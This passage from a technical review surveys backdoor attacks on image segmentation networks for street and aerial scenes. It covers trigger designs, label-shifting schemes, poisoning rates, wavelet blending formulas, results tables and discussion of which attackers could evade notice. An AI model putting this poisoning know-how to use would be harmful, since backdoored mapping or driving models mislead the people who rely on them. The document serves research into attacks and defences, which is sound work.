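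The wall trigger needs no change to the images, so a labelling contractor could plant a one-to-one backdoor of this kind by changing only the masks. It would work on about three quarters of the victim pixels. The contractor would have to change many masks, though, because the attack relabelled the people in every training image that contained both a person and a wall.

Li and colleagues tested no defences. They argued that Neural Cleanse and similar methods would require too much computation, because the defender would have to search every pair of classes. The 19 classes of the Cityscapes street scenes would require 342 searches, which is slow but feasible, and a defender could start with the pairs that would do the most harm. Brosch and Maag (2026) report in *RePAIR* that Mao, Qian and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to segmentation in 2023.

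Later attempts to repeat the attack gave very different results. Lan and colleagues added the black line to 5% of the Cityscapes training images and reached an ASR of 35%. *ConSeg* used a natural object as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%, and reported ASRs from 74% to 96% on Cityscapes across six networks. Zhang and colleagues measured only 18% in their 2026 re-examination of segmentation backdoors. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists low success rates as a weakness of the method, but these tests also differ in data, classes and trigger, so no single figure describes the attack's strength.

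### Why a trigger can change pixels it does not touch

The black line lies along the top edge of the image, far from most of the pixels whose class it changes. It can affect them because it falls within their receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a given output pixel. One layer of 3 × 3 filters has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and a second layer widens it to 5. Each time the encoder halves the grid, each later layer adds twice as much width.

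Segmentation networks extend this reach on purpose. DeepLab, the family of networks most used in these experiments, spreads out the points at which a filter reads its input:

$$y[i] = \sum_{k} x[i + r \cdot k]\, w[k]$$

Here $x$ is the input grid, $w$ holds the filter's weights and $r$ is the spacing between them. A filter three weights wide spans $2r+1$ positions. With a spacing of 12, it spans 25 positions, or about 200 pixels of the original image if the encoder has shrunk the image eightfold. DeepLab runs filters with different spacings in parallel and joins their results, a step called atrous spatial pyramid pooling. SegFormer, a newer network, has attention layers in which each position can draw on the whole image.

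A wide receptive field makes it possible for distant pixels to influence a prediction, but their influence may be weak. If a network can recognise a car by its wheels and windows, a wall 150 pixels away adds little useful information, so ordinary training may not teach the network to rely on it.

Context can also weaken an attack, because the network has learned which classes occur together and a car-shaped patch of road may not fit its surroundings. *ConSeg* attributes the modest results of the fine-grained attack to this conflict. It therefore relabels the victim object as the target class, then gives a few random pixels inside the object the labels of classes that often appear near the target, such as sidewalk when the target is road. With four pixels for each of five classes, the ASR was on average 15.6 points higher than the fine-grained attack's. Part of that gain may come from a different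 trigger, but the ASR also rose on every network tested when the extra pixel labels were the only difference.

More recently, Brosch and Maag found that backdoored networks often retain information about the victim class even when they output the target class. In one DeepLab network, this information was still usable in the last layer of the encoder, just before the pyramid pooling. That would make sense if much of the trigger's effect occurs when the network combines distant parts of the image, as pyramid pooling does. In SegFormer, which mixes distant positions throughout, the surviving information was spread over several layers.

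### The Influencer Backdoor Attack

Lan and colleagues built their Influencer Backdoor Attack (IBA), first released in 2023 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2024, around this use of context. They wanted a trigger that an attacker could print and put up in a street without placing it on the victim object or controlling its exact position. The object-free attack that Mao, Qian and colleagues published in 2023 instead needs the trigger to be on the object that should change class. This is harder to arrange, because targeting passing cars would require a sticker on each one rather than a printed picture on a wall.

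In the basic version of IBA, the attacker pastes a small Hello Kitty picture at a random place in a training image, avoiding the victim pixels, and changes the labels of all victim pixels to the target class. The main experiments relabelled cars as road in Cityscapes and people as background in PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. The picture measured 55 × 55 pixels in Cityscapes, about 0.6% of each 512 × 1024 image, and 15 × 15 pixels in VOC.

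Lan and colleagues then tried two ways to strengthen the link between the trigger and the victim pixels. Nearest-neighbour injection pastes the trigger as close as possible to a victim object. The attacker measures the distance from the trigger's centre $T_c$ to the closest pixel in the victim area $X_{vp}$,

$$d = \min_{p \in X_{vp}} \| T_c - p \|_2$$

and picks the allowed position with the smallest $d$, up to 60 pixels in Cityscapes. The trigger then lies well inside the receptive field of many victim pixels, so the network learns the connection easily.

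Pixel random labelling leaves the trigger at a random position and changes some of the other labels in the mask. After relabelling the victim object, the attacker gives each of 50,000 other pixels the label of a random class from the same image. Lan and colleagues reason that this forces the network to use more of the scene.

A small calculation supports them. If an image contains ten classes and a tenth of its pixels get a random label from among them, the loss is lowest when the network assigns a probability of 0.91 to a pixel's true class and 0.01 to each of the other nine. The network can do this only if it knows which classes appear in the image. In line with this, replacing the labels with a blank value or one fixed class did not help the attack. Drawing them from all the classes in the dataset raised the ASR, but accuracy elsewhere was lower.

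A simpler explanation may be that detecting the trigger lets the network reduce its loss on pixels all over the image, because only images with a trigger have scrambled masks. Scrambling the masks of some images without a trigger as well would show which explanation is right.

This method is easy to detect. The 50,000 pixels make up almost 10% of a Cityscapes mask and would show up as coloured specks all over it. Someone who opened the file would see them, and a simple program that looks for isolated pixels would find them too.

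### Success by distance and poisoning rate

The table gives the ASR on Cityscapes with DeepLabV3, by the distance in pixels between the trigger and the nearest car in the test images.

| Poisoning rate and method | 0–60 | 60–90 | 90–120 | 120–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, random position | 27.7% | 26.3% | 24.4% | 24.0% |
| 1%, nearest neighbour | 54.9% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 9.4% |
| 1%, random labelling | 66.9% | 68.7% | 67.2% | 65.2% |
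| 5%, random position | 62.1% | 62.1% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| 5%, nearest neighbour | 82.5% | 57.4% | 50.1% | 45.6% |
| 5%, random labelling | 92.5% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |

At 1% poisoning, placing the trigger near the cars during training doubled the ASR when the trigger was also near a car in the test. When the trigger was more than 90 pixels away, this method did worse than random placement, because the network had only seen the trigger near cars. Random labelling worked at every distance. Combining the two methods made distant triggers less effective again. At 5% poisoning, the ASR was 94% for near triggers but 46% for the farthest. Lan and colleagues suspect that a network doesn't learn the distant connection when it can learn the easier nearby one.

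The methods' ASRs become more similar as the poisoning rate rises. At a rate of 20%, all three had an ASR above 93% for near triggers. On VOC, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 3% increased the ASR of nearest-neighbour injection from 16% to 84%. SegFormer was easier to attack than the other networks, which is consistent with its access to the whole image. At a poisoning rate of 1% with random placement, its ASR was 63%, compared with 28% for DeepLabV3.

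Larger triggers also worked better. On Cityscapes at a 10% poisoning rate, a trigger picture 25 pixels wide had no effect, but the ASR was 14% at 30 pixels and 73% at 55 pixels. At 105 pixels the ASR reached 94%, but the mIoU on clean images fell from 73.4% to 68.2%. In the main DeepLabV3 experiments on Cityscapes, clean mIoU never fell more than about one point below the unpoisoned network's 73.6%.

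Some of the published figures should be treated with caution. For DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, Lan and colleagues list two accuracy scores for each of 21 attack settings, one for clean images and one for the non-victim pixels of triggered images. The two scores differ by exactly 2.00 points in every setting, although they come from different images and sets of classes. The distance results also look similar across networks. At 1% poisoning, the ASR of nearest-neighbour injection in the farthest band is 17.2% of its ASR in the nearest band on DeepLabV3, PSPNet and SegFormer alike. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely. The detailed effect of distance is therefore best treated as a result for one network on one dataset.

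Independent studies support the central finding. *ConSeg* repeated the attack on Cityscapes with six networks and obtained an ASR between 94% and 100%, and Zhang and colleagues obtained 83% on other street scenes. It is less clear whether a trigger works better on the object itself. Lan and colleagues found almost no difference when they let the trigger cover victim pixels. But in an attack that Zhang and colleagues designed themselves, the ASR for cars fell from 94% to 70% when they moved the trigger from the middle of the car to somewhere outside it.

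### A printed trigger in the street

Lan and colleagues also printed the Hello Kitty picture on a sheet 84 cm square and put it on roads and trees, among other places. They filmed each scene with and without the sheet and took 265 frames from the videos. When 10% of the training images were poisoned, the networks labelled 60.2% of the car pixels as road under the basic attack, 63.5% under nearest-neighbour injection and 64.3% under random labelling.

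The attack therefore works in the physical world, though less well. The digital test at the same poisoning rate gave 72%, 87% and 95%, so the two improved methods lost most of their advantage in the physical test. One likely cause is that the networks had learned a trigger of one fixed size, whereas the sheet's apparent size varied with the camera's position.

The measurement is also less certain because a clean network, not a person, labelled the cars. It labelled the video without the sheet, and those labels served as the correct answer for the video with the sheet. If the camera shifted slightly between takes, some pixels that had shown a car would show road, and a correct prediction of "road" would count as a successful attack. The results do not include a clean network's score on the frames with the sheet, which would show how large this error is.

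### Fine-tuning and pruning

Lan and colleagues tried two defences on DeepLabV3 networks trained with 20% poisoned images. In the first, they trained the network for ten more rounds on clean images. In the second, they removed the least active channels (groups of neurons that share a filter) from the last convolutional layer, as in fine-pruning but without the retraining. The table shows the ASR after each defence.

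| Attack | No defence | Trained on 1% clean images | 5% | 10% | 30 of 256 channels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random position | 93.0% | 91.1% | 41.7% | 7.7% | 84.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 95.5% | 95.2% | 59.1% | 55.1% | 93.5% |
| Random labelling | 96.8% | 95.5% | 47.1% | 29.5% | 92.7% |

Pruning barely reduced the ASR and lowered the clean mIoU by 11 to 16 points.

Further training helped only with enough clean data. With the 10% listed in the table, about 300 street scenes with trustworthy masks, the nearest-neighbour backdoor still worked on more than half of the car pixels. The appendix gives 15% for what looks like the same test, so the exact amount of clean data is uncertain. Lan and colleagues conclude that an attacker who expects a defence and can control the distance between trigger and victim should prefer nearest-neighbour injection. They did not test methods that search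 for the trigger or the poisoned images, because it was unclear how to adapt them to segmentation.

### What carries over to aerial images

None of these experiments used aerial images. The relabelling should still work on them, since it only edits masks, regardless of what the pixels show. The networks used for aerial images are also of the same general kind and use context in the same way.

The attack success rate (ASR) also varied with the pair of classes. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the basic influencer attack made the model label buildings as sky with an ASR of 92%, but riders as road with an ASR of only 64%. Lan and colleagues attribute the first figure to buildings bordering on the sky in street views. Aerial images taken from straight above contain no sky. They do show cars on roads, but the cars cover far fewer pixels than in street photographs, and none of these studies measured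 how the ASR changes with the size of the victim.

Tiling could disrupt the attack during training. A single trigger in a Vaihingen image would appear in fewer than 2% of the random squares that Dräger and colleagues cut for training, but the false labels would appear in every square containing cars. Most of the cars labelled as road would therefore appear without the trigger, and the network might learn to miss cars even when the trigger is absent. The owner would notice that in an ordinary test. To avoid this, an attacker would have to repeat the trigger across the whole image or poison the squares after they are cut.

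At inference, even a wide receptive field ends at the edge of the tile, and a 256-pixel tile of Vaihingen is only 23 m across. So a black line along the top of a large image would affect only the top row of tiles.

The 84 cm sheet from Lan and colleagues' street test would be only about 9 pixels wide at Vaihingen's resolution and little more than one pixel wide at Zurich Summer's. It would have to be 5 m wide to cover 55 pixels in Vaihingen and 34 m wide in Zurich Summer. These figures are only a guide, because the smallest size that works depends on the data, as the 15-pixel trigger for VOC shows. Aerial images also have no fixed up and down, so the network would need to recognise the pattern at any angle, which the street experiments did not require.

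A natural object such as a swimming pool avoids the problem of size because it is already large enough to see from the air. Li and colleagues' results with the wall make such a trigger plausible, but their images showed ordinary scenes photographed at close range.

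## Backdoors in satellite and aerial images, 2022

In 2022 two groups planted backdoors in networks trained on satellite and aerial images. The first group worked on scene classification, in which a network gives a whole satellite image one label, such as harbour or forest. The second attacked segmentation as well, using a trigger that covers the entire image, so it remains however an operator cuts the image into tiles.

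### A white square in satellite scenes

Brewer, Lin and Runfola (2022), in *Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks*, used a plain white square of 25 × 25 pixels as the trigger. They attacked networks trained on two datasets, one of which was UC Merced. It has 21 classes of 100 images each, and each image is 256 × 256 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel. The square covers about 1% of such an image and would be 7.5 m wide on the ground, roughly the size of a small flat roof.

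The other dataset consisted of road images. *Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022), a dissertation that includes the study as a chapter, describes a model that grades roads as high, middle or low quality from images with 30 cm pixels. Its training labels came from phones in moving cars, which recorded how much the cars shook. A falsified road grade would be much harder to notice than a false "harbour" label, which anyone can check by looking at the image.

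Brewer and colleagues found that the attack's success ranged from 0 to 100%, depending strongly on which classes the attacker combined and on features common in satellite images. An average over all classes would hide this variation. A plausible reason for it is that bright rectangles are common in such images, so a white square is easier to distinguish in a forest than among pale roofs.

Brewer and colleagues then tried two existing defences, Neural Cleanse and activation clustering, and found them generally ineffective. Activation clustering looks for poisoned images in the training set. For each label, the defender records the network's internal response to every image with that label and splits the responses into two groups. If an attacker has added relabelled images, they should end up in a separate group. Neural Cleanse's failure is more surprising, because it searches for small fixed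 patches. Perhaps small natural features already push these networks towards certain classes, so a planted patch doesn't stand out.

Brewer and colleagues also propose their own method, Class Similarity-Enhanced Activation Clustering (CSAC), which, as its name indicates, considers how similar the classes are. This matters in a dataset like UC Merced, which has separate classes for dense, medium-density and sparse housing. Images that an attacker moved from one housing class to another would look much like the other images in their new class and might not form a separate cluster. The paper presents CSAC as a way to diagnose vulnerability to poisoning, not to remove a backdoor. Like spectral signatures, CSAC needs one label per image, so it can't be applied directly to segmentation.

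### Blending only the coarse part of the trigger

Dräger and colleagues considered the white square too easy to detect. Their wavelet transform-based attack (WABA) mixes a second picture into the whole image, as Chen and colleagues did in 2017, but leaves out that picture's fine detail.

A wavelet transform separates an image into coarse and fine parts. It multiplies the pixels $f[m,n]$ by small patterns and adds up the results. For an image of $M \times N$ pixels, the coarse part consists of the approximation coefficients

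$$W_\phi[j_0,k,r] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{MN}} \sum_{m}\sum_{n} f[m,n]\,\phi_{j_0,k,r}[m,n]$$

where $k$ and $r$ give the pattern's position and $j_0$ its scale. The pattern $\phi$ acts as a local average. Three other patterns, the wavelets, produce the detail coefficients, which record changes in the horizontal, vertical and diagonal directions. The values of each wavelet add up to zero, so a patch of uniform brightness has no detail. The two sets of coefficients together contain the whole image, and the reverse transform restores it.

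To poison an image $x$ with a trigger picture $\tilde{x}$, the attacker takes three steps:

1. Decompose both pictures: $x_{app}, x_{det} \leftarrow Dec(x,l)$ and $\tilde{x}_{app}, \tilde{x}_{det} \leftarrow Dec(\tilde{x},l)$.
2. Blend the coarse parts: $x'_{app} = (1-\alpha)\,x_{app} + \alpha\,\tilde{x}_{app}$.
3. Rebuild the image from the blended coarse part and its own detail: $\hat{x} \leftarrow Rec(x'_{app}, x_{det})$.

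The attacker discards the trigger's detail $\tilde{x}_{det}$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the trigger, and the level $l$ sets how coarse the approximation is. At level 1, each approximation coefficient summarises a block of about 2 × 2 pixels. Each further level decomposes the approximation again and doubles the width of this block.

### One block worked through

The Haar wavelet is the simplest one and works on separate blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. Take the block

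$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 104 \\ 96 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its approximation coefficient is half the sum of the four pixels, or twice their mean, which is 200. Each detail coefficient is half the difference between the sums of two pairs of pixels. It is $(100-104+96-100)/2 = -4$ for the left and right columns, $(100+104-96-100)/2 = 4$ for the top and bottom rows, and 0 for the two diagonals.

Suppose the trigger block has a mean of 110 and therefore an approximation coefficient of 220. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the blended coefficient is

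$$0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 220 = 208$$

The top left pixel of the rebuilt block is half the sum of all four coefficients, $(208-4+4+0)/2 = 104$. The other pixels use the same numbers with some of the signs reversed:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 104 & 108 \\ 100 & 104 \end{pmatrix}$$

Every pixel has risen by 4, so the differences between them are unchanged. In general, all four pixels move by $\alpha$ times the gap between the two means. Only the mean of the trigger's four values matters, so the result would be the same if they were 110 throughout or alternated between 90 and 130. In plain blending, the alternating values would show up as a faint checkerboard.

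A brighter trigger makes the change easy to see next to an unaltered block. If the trigger block has a mean of 200, its coefficient is 400, and the blended coefficient is $0.6 \times 200 + 0.4 \times 400 = 280$. The pixels become 140, 144, 136 and 140, each 40 higher than before. The wavelet step removes the trigger's fine texture but doesn't limit the change in brightness, so whether people notice the attack depends on the trigger image.

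Even a medium grey trigger changes bright and dark areas considerably. With a trigger value of 110 everywhere, a shadow at 30 rises to 62 and a pale roof at 230 falls to 182. The gap between them shrinks from 200 to 120, while the texture within each keeps its full contrast. The result might look to a person like an ordinary photograph taken in flat light.

Dräger and colleagues used level 2 and the bior4.4 wavelet. Its patterns are longer than Haar's and overlap from block to block, so the actual pixel changes are smoother than in this example. At level 2, a coefficient summarises about 4 × 4 pixels, which is a square about 36 cm wide on the ground in Vaihingen and 2.5 m wide in Zurich Summer. A house in the trigger picture would still be recognisable after the filtering, so the attacker needs a trigger with little visible structure.

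### Mixup and Mixcut triggers

Dräger and colleagues took their two kinds of trigger from earlier research on adversarial examples for remote sensing. Both combine ten images from the dataset under attack. Mixup averages them:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{1}{n_{mix}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{mix}} x_i, \qquad n_{mix} = 10$$

Mixcut cuts a slice from each and stacks the slices into one picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{n_{mix}} M_i \odot x_i$$

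Here $M_i$ is a grid of zeros and ones that selects the pixels taken from image $x_i$, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. Every poisoned image in a dataset receives the same trigger.

Averaging removes most of the images' structure. If the ten images are unrelated, their average has about a third of the contrast of a single image ($1/\sqrt{10}$), and about an eighth remains after blending at $\alpha = 0.4$. Mixup therefore adds a nearly uniform tint in the dataset's typical colours, which explains why Dräger and colleagues describe the result as a slight change of visual style. Mixcut keeps the full contrast of its slices and left horizontal patterns that looked like watermarks. Nguyen and Tran had tested whether people could find their warped images, but Dräger and colleagues judged visibility only from example images.

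The formulas assume that each of the ten images comes from a different class, which makes sense for scenes with one label each. Vaihingen has only six classes, and each of its images contains several, so the attacker needs another way to choose ten images, which Dräger and colleagues don't describe. IARAI, the Vienna institute where they worked, published code that reads the trigger from an image file, so other attackers can use any picture.

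### Moving every label to the next class

The attacker numbers the $K$ classes from 0 to $K-1$ and moves every pixel of a poisoned mask up by one:

$$\hat{y}^{(h,w)} = \left(y^{(h,w)} + 1\right) \bmod K$$

The modulo operation maps the last class back to the first. This all-to-all attack gives every pixel a wrong label, whereas the usual segmentation backdoor, as Zhang and colleagues note, changes only specific regions of a mask.

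The training masks therefore assign each pixel a particular wrong class, but Dräger and colleagues call the attack untargeted, and their ASR doesn't show whether the networks learned the shift. In the example maps for Zurich Summer, the attacked network labelled water as railway, the next class in the paper's printed list. In those for Vaihingen, it labelled impervious surface (roads and other sealed ground) as car, although the next class in the printed list is building. The code may number the classes in a different order.

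### Results on Vaihingen and Zurich Summer

Dräger and colleagues compared WABA with three older methods, all at a poisoning rate of 30%. Their version of BadNets put white diagonal marks in the middle of the image, the method of Brewer and colleagues put a white square in the top left corner, and WaNet warped the image slightly. For each network on Vaihingen, the table lists the mF1 on clean images, followed by the ASR.

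| Attack | FCN-8s | U-Net | PSPNet | LinkNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 / not given | 83.0 / not given | 83.1 / not given | 82.2 / not given |
| BadNets | 75.4 / 18.5% | 80.9 / 17.0% | 82.9 / 15.9% | 82.2 / 16.3% |
| White square | 52.6 / 41.7% | 54.8 / 37.5% | 82.2 / 15.5% | 80.8 / 16.6% |
| WaNet | 57.5 / 32.7% | 38.5 / 38.9% | 55.1 / 37.6% | 33.2 / 58.2% |
| WABA-Mixup | 75.2 / 86.4% | 81.1 / 85.9% | 82.3 / 85.3% | 80.8 / 86.0% |
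| WABA-Mixcut | 70.8 / 84.8% | 67.9 / 86.6% | 77.9 / 86.2% | 65.5 / 85.8% |

With U-Net, WABA-Mixup reached an ASR of 85.88%, compared with 17.04% for BadNets. The network poisoned with WABA-Mixup had a clean mF1 of 81.07, compared with 83.03 for the unpoisoned network. On Zurich Summer, WABA-Mixup's ASR was between 87% and 90% on the four networks, and clean mF1 fell by one to four points.

The attack also worked on ten other segmentation networks. Across all fourteen, the mF1 on triggered Vaihingen images was between 10.8 and 12.4. Nine of the fourteen lost less than 2.5 points on clean images. SegNet, one of the weaker networks, lost the most, almost 11 points, which is enough for its owner to suspect a problem. On Zurich Summer, another of the weaker networks, FCN-16s, lost the most, at 11 points, while ContextNet scored slightly higher on clean images after poisoning than before.

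The two triggers were about equally successful on triggered images, but Mixcut reduced performance on clean images much more. On Zurich Summer, PSPNet's clean mF1 fell from 77.9 to 54.2 with Mixcut and only to 76.8 with Mixup. In scene classification, by contrast, Mixcut was generally the better trigger. The segmentation networks were trained on random squares cut from large aerial images, which may explain the difference. If the attacker blends in the trigger before the victim cuts a square, the square contains only part of the trigger. Every part of a Mixup trigger looks much the same, but each part of a Mixcut trigger comes from a different photograph, so the network has to learn several triggers at once.

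About 14% of pixels in triggered Vaihingen images still received their correct class under WABA-Mixup. Some of these may be correct by chance. If a network mistakes a tree for low vegetation, and the backdoor turns low vegetation into tree, the two errors cancel out.

### Low scores as ordinary error

Because this ASR also counts ordinary mistakes, it needs a baseline from an unpoisoned network, which Dräger and colleagues don't give.

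The scene classification results allow a closer check because they include both accuracy on clean images and errors on triggered images for the same network. Subtracting the accuracy from 100% gives the network's error on clean images, as the table does for ResNet18, a classification network. AID is a second satellite dataset, with 10,000 images in 30 classes.

| Attack on ResNet18 | UC Merced: errors on clean images | UC Merced: errors on triggered images | AID: errors on clean images | AID: errors on triggered images |
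|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.3% | 42.4% | 6.6% | 92.5% |
| White square | 16.3% | 45.1% | 6.9% | 93.6% |
| WaNet | 17.3% | 21.3% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| WABA-Mixup | 7.8% | 73.3% | 8.3% | 96.2% |
| WABA-Mixcut | 6.2% | 88.8% | 6.4% | 97.6% |

On AID, WaNet planted practically no backdoor and just made the networks less accurate. Its ASR on one network was 23.9%, but that network made almost as many errors without the trigger. On the other three classification networks, too, the error rate on triggered images was at most about two points higher than on clean ones. This is what one would expect if a network can't detect the trigger. 30% of the training images then carry the next class's label for no detectable reason. The true class remains the best guess, but the contradictory labels interfere with learning.

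The segmentation scores fit the same pattern, although the clean measure there is mF1, which doesn't allow a simple subtraction. Of the twelve Vaihingen results for BadNets, the white square and WaNet, the six with clean mF1 above 75 had an ASR below 19%, while the six with clean mF1 below 60 had an ASR above 32%. The attacks thus appeared more successful on networks whose performance on ordinary images had fallen further. On PSPNet and LinkNet, BadNets and the white square also had nearly the same ASR, between 15.5% and 16.6%, although they use different marks in different places. That would be a strange coincidence if both backdoors worked, but not if the networks were unaffected by the triggers and made their usual mistakes.

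BadNets' scores of 16 to 18% on Vaihingen may therefore be little more than ordinary error. On Zurich Summer, the white square scored 8.6% on PSPNet, so the network labelled more than 91% of the pixels in triggered images correctly. WABA's scores are too high to be explained this way. Even if ordinary error accounts for 16 of its 86 points on Vaihingen, that still leaves 70 points.

The table may also explain why the older triggers failed in segmentation. BadNets and the white square worked well on AID scenes, so networks can learn such marks under an all-to-all attack. Both triggers did worse on UC Merced, perhaps because it has fewer images. A 30% poisoning rate gives about 50 poisoned training images per class on AID but only 15 on UC Merced, and the network must learn a different wrong label for each class.

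In segmentation, the older attacks may have scored low because the models were trained on random squares cut from the images. IARAI's code poisons a dataset before training starts. If Dräger and colleagues prepared the older attacks this way too, nearly all squares from a poisoned image contained shifted labels but no trigger. WABA's trigger covers the whole image, so every square contains part of it. Stamping the small triggers on the squares themselves would have been a fairer test. BadNets scored higher in a later study, so these results don't establish that it fails on aerial images in general.

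Vaihingen has eleven training images, so an attacker who poisons whole images cannot poison exactly 30% of them. The closest option is three images, or 27%. Dräger and colleagues also report only one score per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few points between networks or settings may be due to chance.

### Strength, poisoning rate and decomposition level

Dräger and colleagues varied the blending weight $\alpha$ and the poisoning rate together. A higher poisoning rate generally raised the ASR and lowered accuracy on clean images. A higher $\alpha$ raised both the ASR and clean accuracy, because a network can more easily distinguish poisoned images from clean ones when the trigger is strong. A faint trigger in many images is therefore the worst case for the attacker. On UC Merced with $\alpha = 0.1$, clean accuracy was around 92% when the attacker poisoned 10%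 of the images and around 63% at 40%. They chose $\alpha = 0.4$ and a poisoning rate of 30% as a compromise, since a stronger trigger is also easier to see.

The decomposition level determines how much of the trigger remains. The table gives the results of WABA-Mixup on FCN-8s. The second column is the approximate width in pixels that one coefficient represents.

| Level | Width | Vaihingen, clean mF1 | Vaihingen, ASR | Zurich Summer, clean mF1 | Zurich Summer, ASR |
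|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 79.7 | 85.8% | 77.0 | 86.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 75.2 | 86.4% | 74.6 | 87.0% |
| 3 | 8 | 77.8 | 86.3% | 72.4 | 89.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 77.9 | 82.5% | 58.3 | 86.9% |
| 8 | 256 | 60.1 | 67.4% | 46.7 | 82.0% |
| 10 | 1024 | 53.9 | 61.6% | 51.4 | 71.2% |

At level 8, one coefficient is as wide as a training square. Within a square, the trigger is then little more than a gradual change in brightness or colour, which is hard for a network to distinguish from a difference in lighting. Clean mF1 falls by more than 20 points on Vaihingen and more than 30 on Zurich Summer, so ordinary errors again account for much of the remaining ASR. Level 5 still works on Vaihingen, where ASR is only four points lower than at level 2. Higher levels change the look of an image less, so an attacker who cared most about stealth might prefer level 5 on that dataset.

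The choice of wavelet had a less consistent effect. Some wavelets gave a high ASR on one dataset but did poorly on others, and Dräger and colleagues picked bior4.4 for its overall performance.

### Does the wavelet step help?

To find out what the wavelets contribute, Dräger and colleagues also blended the same triggers directly into the pixels. They tested this on UC Merced with ResNet18 at $\alpha = 0.4$.

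| Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain blending, Mixup | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| WABA-Mixup | 92.2% | 73.3% |
| Plain blending, Mixcut | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| WABA-Mixcut | 93.8% | 88.8% |

Plain blending worked about as well as WABA. The wavelets improved the appearance of the images, which plain blending at this strength made look much blurrier. An attacker could blend more faintly, but at $\alpha = 0.2$ the ASR of plain blending with Mixup dropped to 36.7%.

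Dräger and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison for segmentation. Of the five attacks they tried on Vaihingen and Zurich Summer, only the two versions of WABA mix another picture into the entire image. That alone could explain why they did much better than the other three attacks, and plain blending might have done just as well.

They also tried the opposite of WABA, keeping the image's own coarse part and blending in the trigger's fine detail. The colours stayed closer to the original, but objects on the ground became blurred and their textures changed. With Mixup, clean accuracy on UC Merced fell to 74.5% and the ASR to 64.1%. With Mixcut, the ASR was 89.1%, about the same as when the trigger's coarse part was blended in, and clean accuracy was 90.3%. Mixup probably did worse because it averages ten images, which leaves little fine detail for a network to recognise, while the slices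 in Mixcut keep theirs.

### Who could carry out the attack

Like plain blending, WABA requires access to the image file, both before training and when the model is in use. A company that processes or delivers satellite images would have this access, and so would an intruder in its systems.

The images may escape notice, but anyone who checks the masks will see that every pixel is mislabelled in almost a third of the training set. The attack therefore better suits someone who trains the model and hands over only the weights.

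The output is just as conspicuous, since a map that shows the streets of a whole town as cars would alarm anyone who saw it. An automatic system that only adds up the area of each class, for instance to estimate how much ground is paved or built over, might include the error in its results. A one-to-one attack would be more useful to an attacker who wants to hide a particular building, but Dräger and colleagues did not test whether a WABA trigger can produce one.

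They tested no defences either, and left them to future work. Fine-tuning on clean images would have been an easy first test. Another would have been to check how the backdoor responds when an operator adjusts the brightness and contrast of incoming images, because the Mixup trigger consists largely of a change in contrast, which routine processing of satellite images might undo or imitate.

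## Whether near-infrared and thermal bands protect a model, 2023 to 2025

Many aerial cameras record near-infrared light, which lies just beyond visible red. Trees look bright in this band because plants reflect it strongly. Thermal cameras record the heat that surfaces give off. These extra bands could hamper an attacker, because a printed trigger may look different or vanish outside visible light. But an attacker could also use them to hide a trigger that doesn't show in an ordinary colour picture. Dräger and colleagues had already backdoored networks trained on Vaihingen, whose images include a near-infrared band, but did not examine what that band contributed.

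### Three attacks on satellite images

Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, compared networks with and without near-infrared input. Their dataset, US3D, consists of satellite images of Atlanta, Jacksonville and Omaha at 0.3 to 0.7 m per pixel. They cut these into 27,021 tiles of 1024 × 1024 pixels, with masks for ground, foliage, buildings, water and elevated roads. They trained DeepLabv3 networks on four kinds of input:

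- colour only;
- near-infrared only;
- both with early fusion, which stacks near-infrared on the three colour bands as a fourth layer of the input image;
- both with late fusion, which passes colour and near-infrared through separate encoders and joins the results just before the part that draws the label map.

The attacker in this study can alter the training data but doesn't know the network. The poisoning rate was 10% throughout. Two of the attacks follow Li and colleagues' fine-grained method. They mark the poisoned tiles with a black line or a black square and label foliage as building in those tiles' masks. The square is 50 pixels wide, so it covers only 0.24% of a tile but spans 15 to 35 m on the ground.

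Bishoff and colleagues designed another attack, the texture attack, to be easier to carry out physically. They covered the building pixels in the poisoned tiles with a picture of foliage, randomly cropped, resized, rotated and recoloured each time, and left the masks unchanged. They compare the result to buildings with roof gardens. At test time they pasted the foliage elsewhere and measured how much of it the network labelled as building. The attack could put buildings on a map where there are none, but it would not hide real ones.

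The attacker leaves the masks unchanged but has to alter the images after annotation, because annotators who saw the altered tiles would mark the pasted areas as foliage. A real roof garden probably would not activate the backdoor, though Bishoff and colleagues did not test this. The networks remained accurate on clean tiles, so they must have distinguished the pasted foliage from ordinary trees, perhaps by traces of the resizing and recolouring.

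### Similar success with every input

The table gives the ASR, the share of attacked pixels that the network labelled as building.

| Input | Black line | Black square | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared only | 92.1% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Colour only | 92.4% | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Both, early fusion | 93.2% | 93.2% | 90.1% |
| Both, late fusion | 93.7% | 92.8% | 91.1% |

All the networks learned the backdoors. A fusion network has the highest attack success rate (ASR) in each column, and Bishoff and colleagues conclude that extra bands improve accuracy at the expense of robustness. The differences are too small to support this. Late fusion ties for the lowest ASR against the square trigger, and early fusion did slightly better than colour alone against the texture trigger. Bishoff and colleagues report only one ASR for each setting and do not measure how much it would vary between training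 runs.

The point at which the network joined the bands also made no clear difference. Bishoff and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of object detection from cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), where late fusion was more robust to adversarial examples. Near-infrared did help in their simulated fog and snow, where both fusion networks were more accurate than the colour network.

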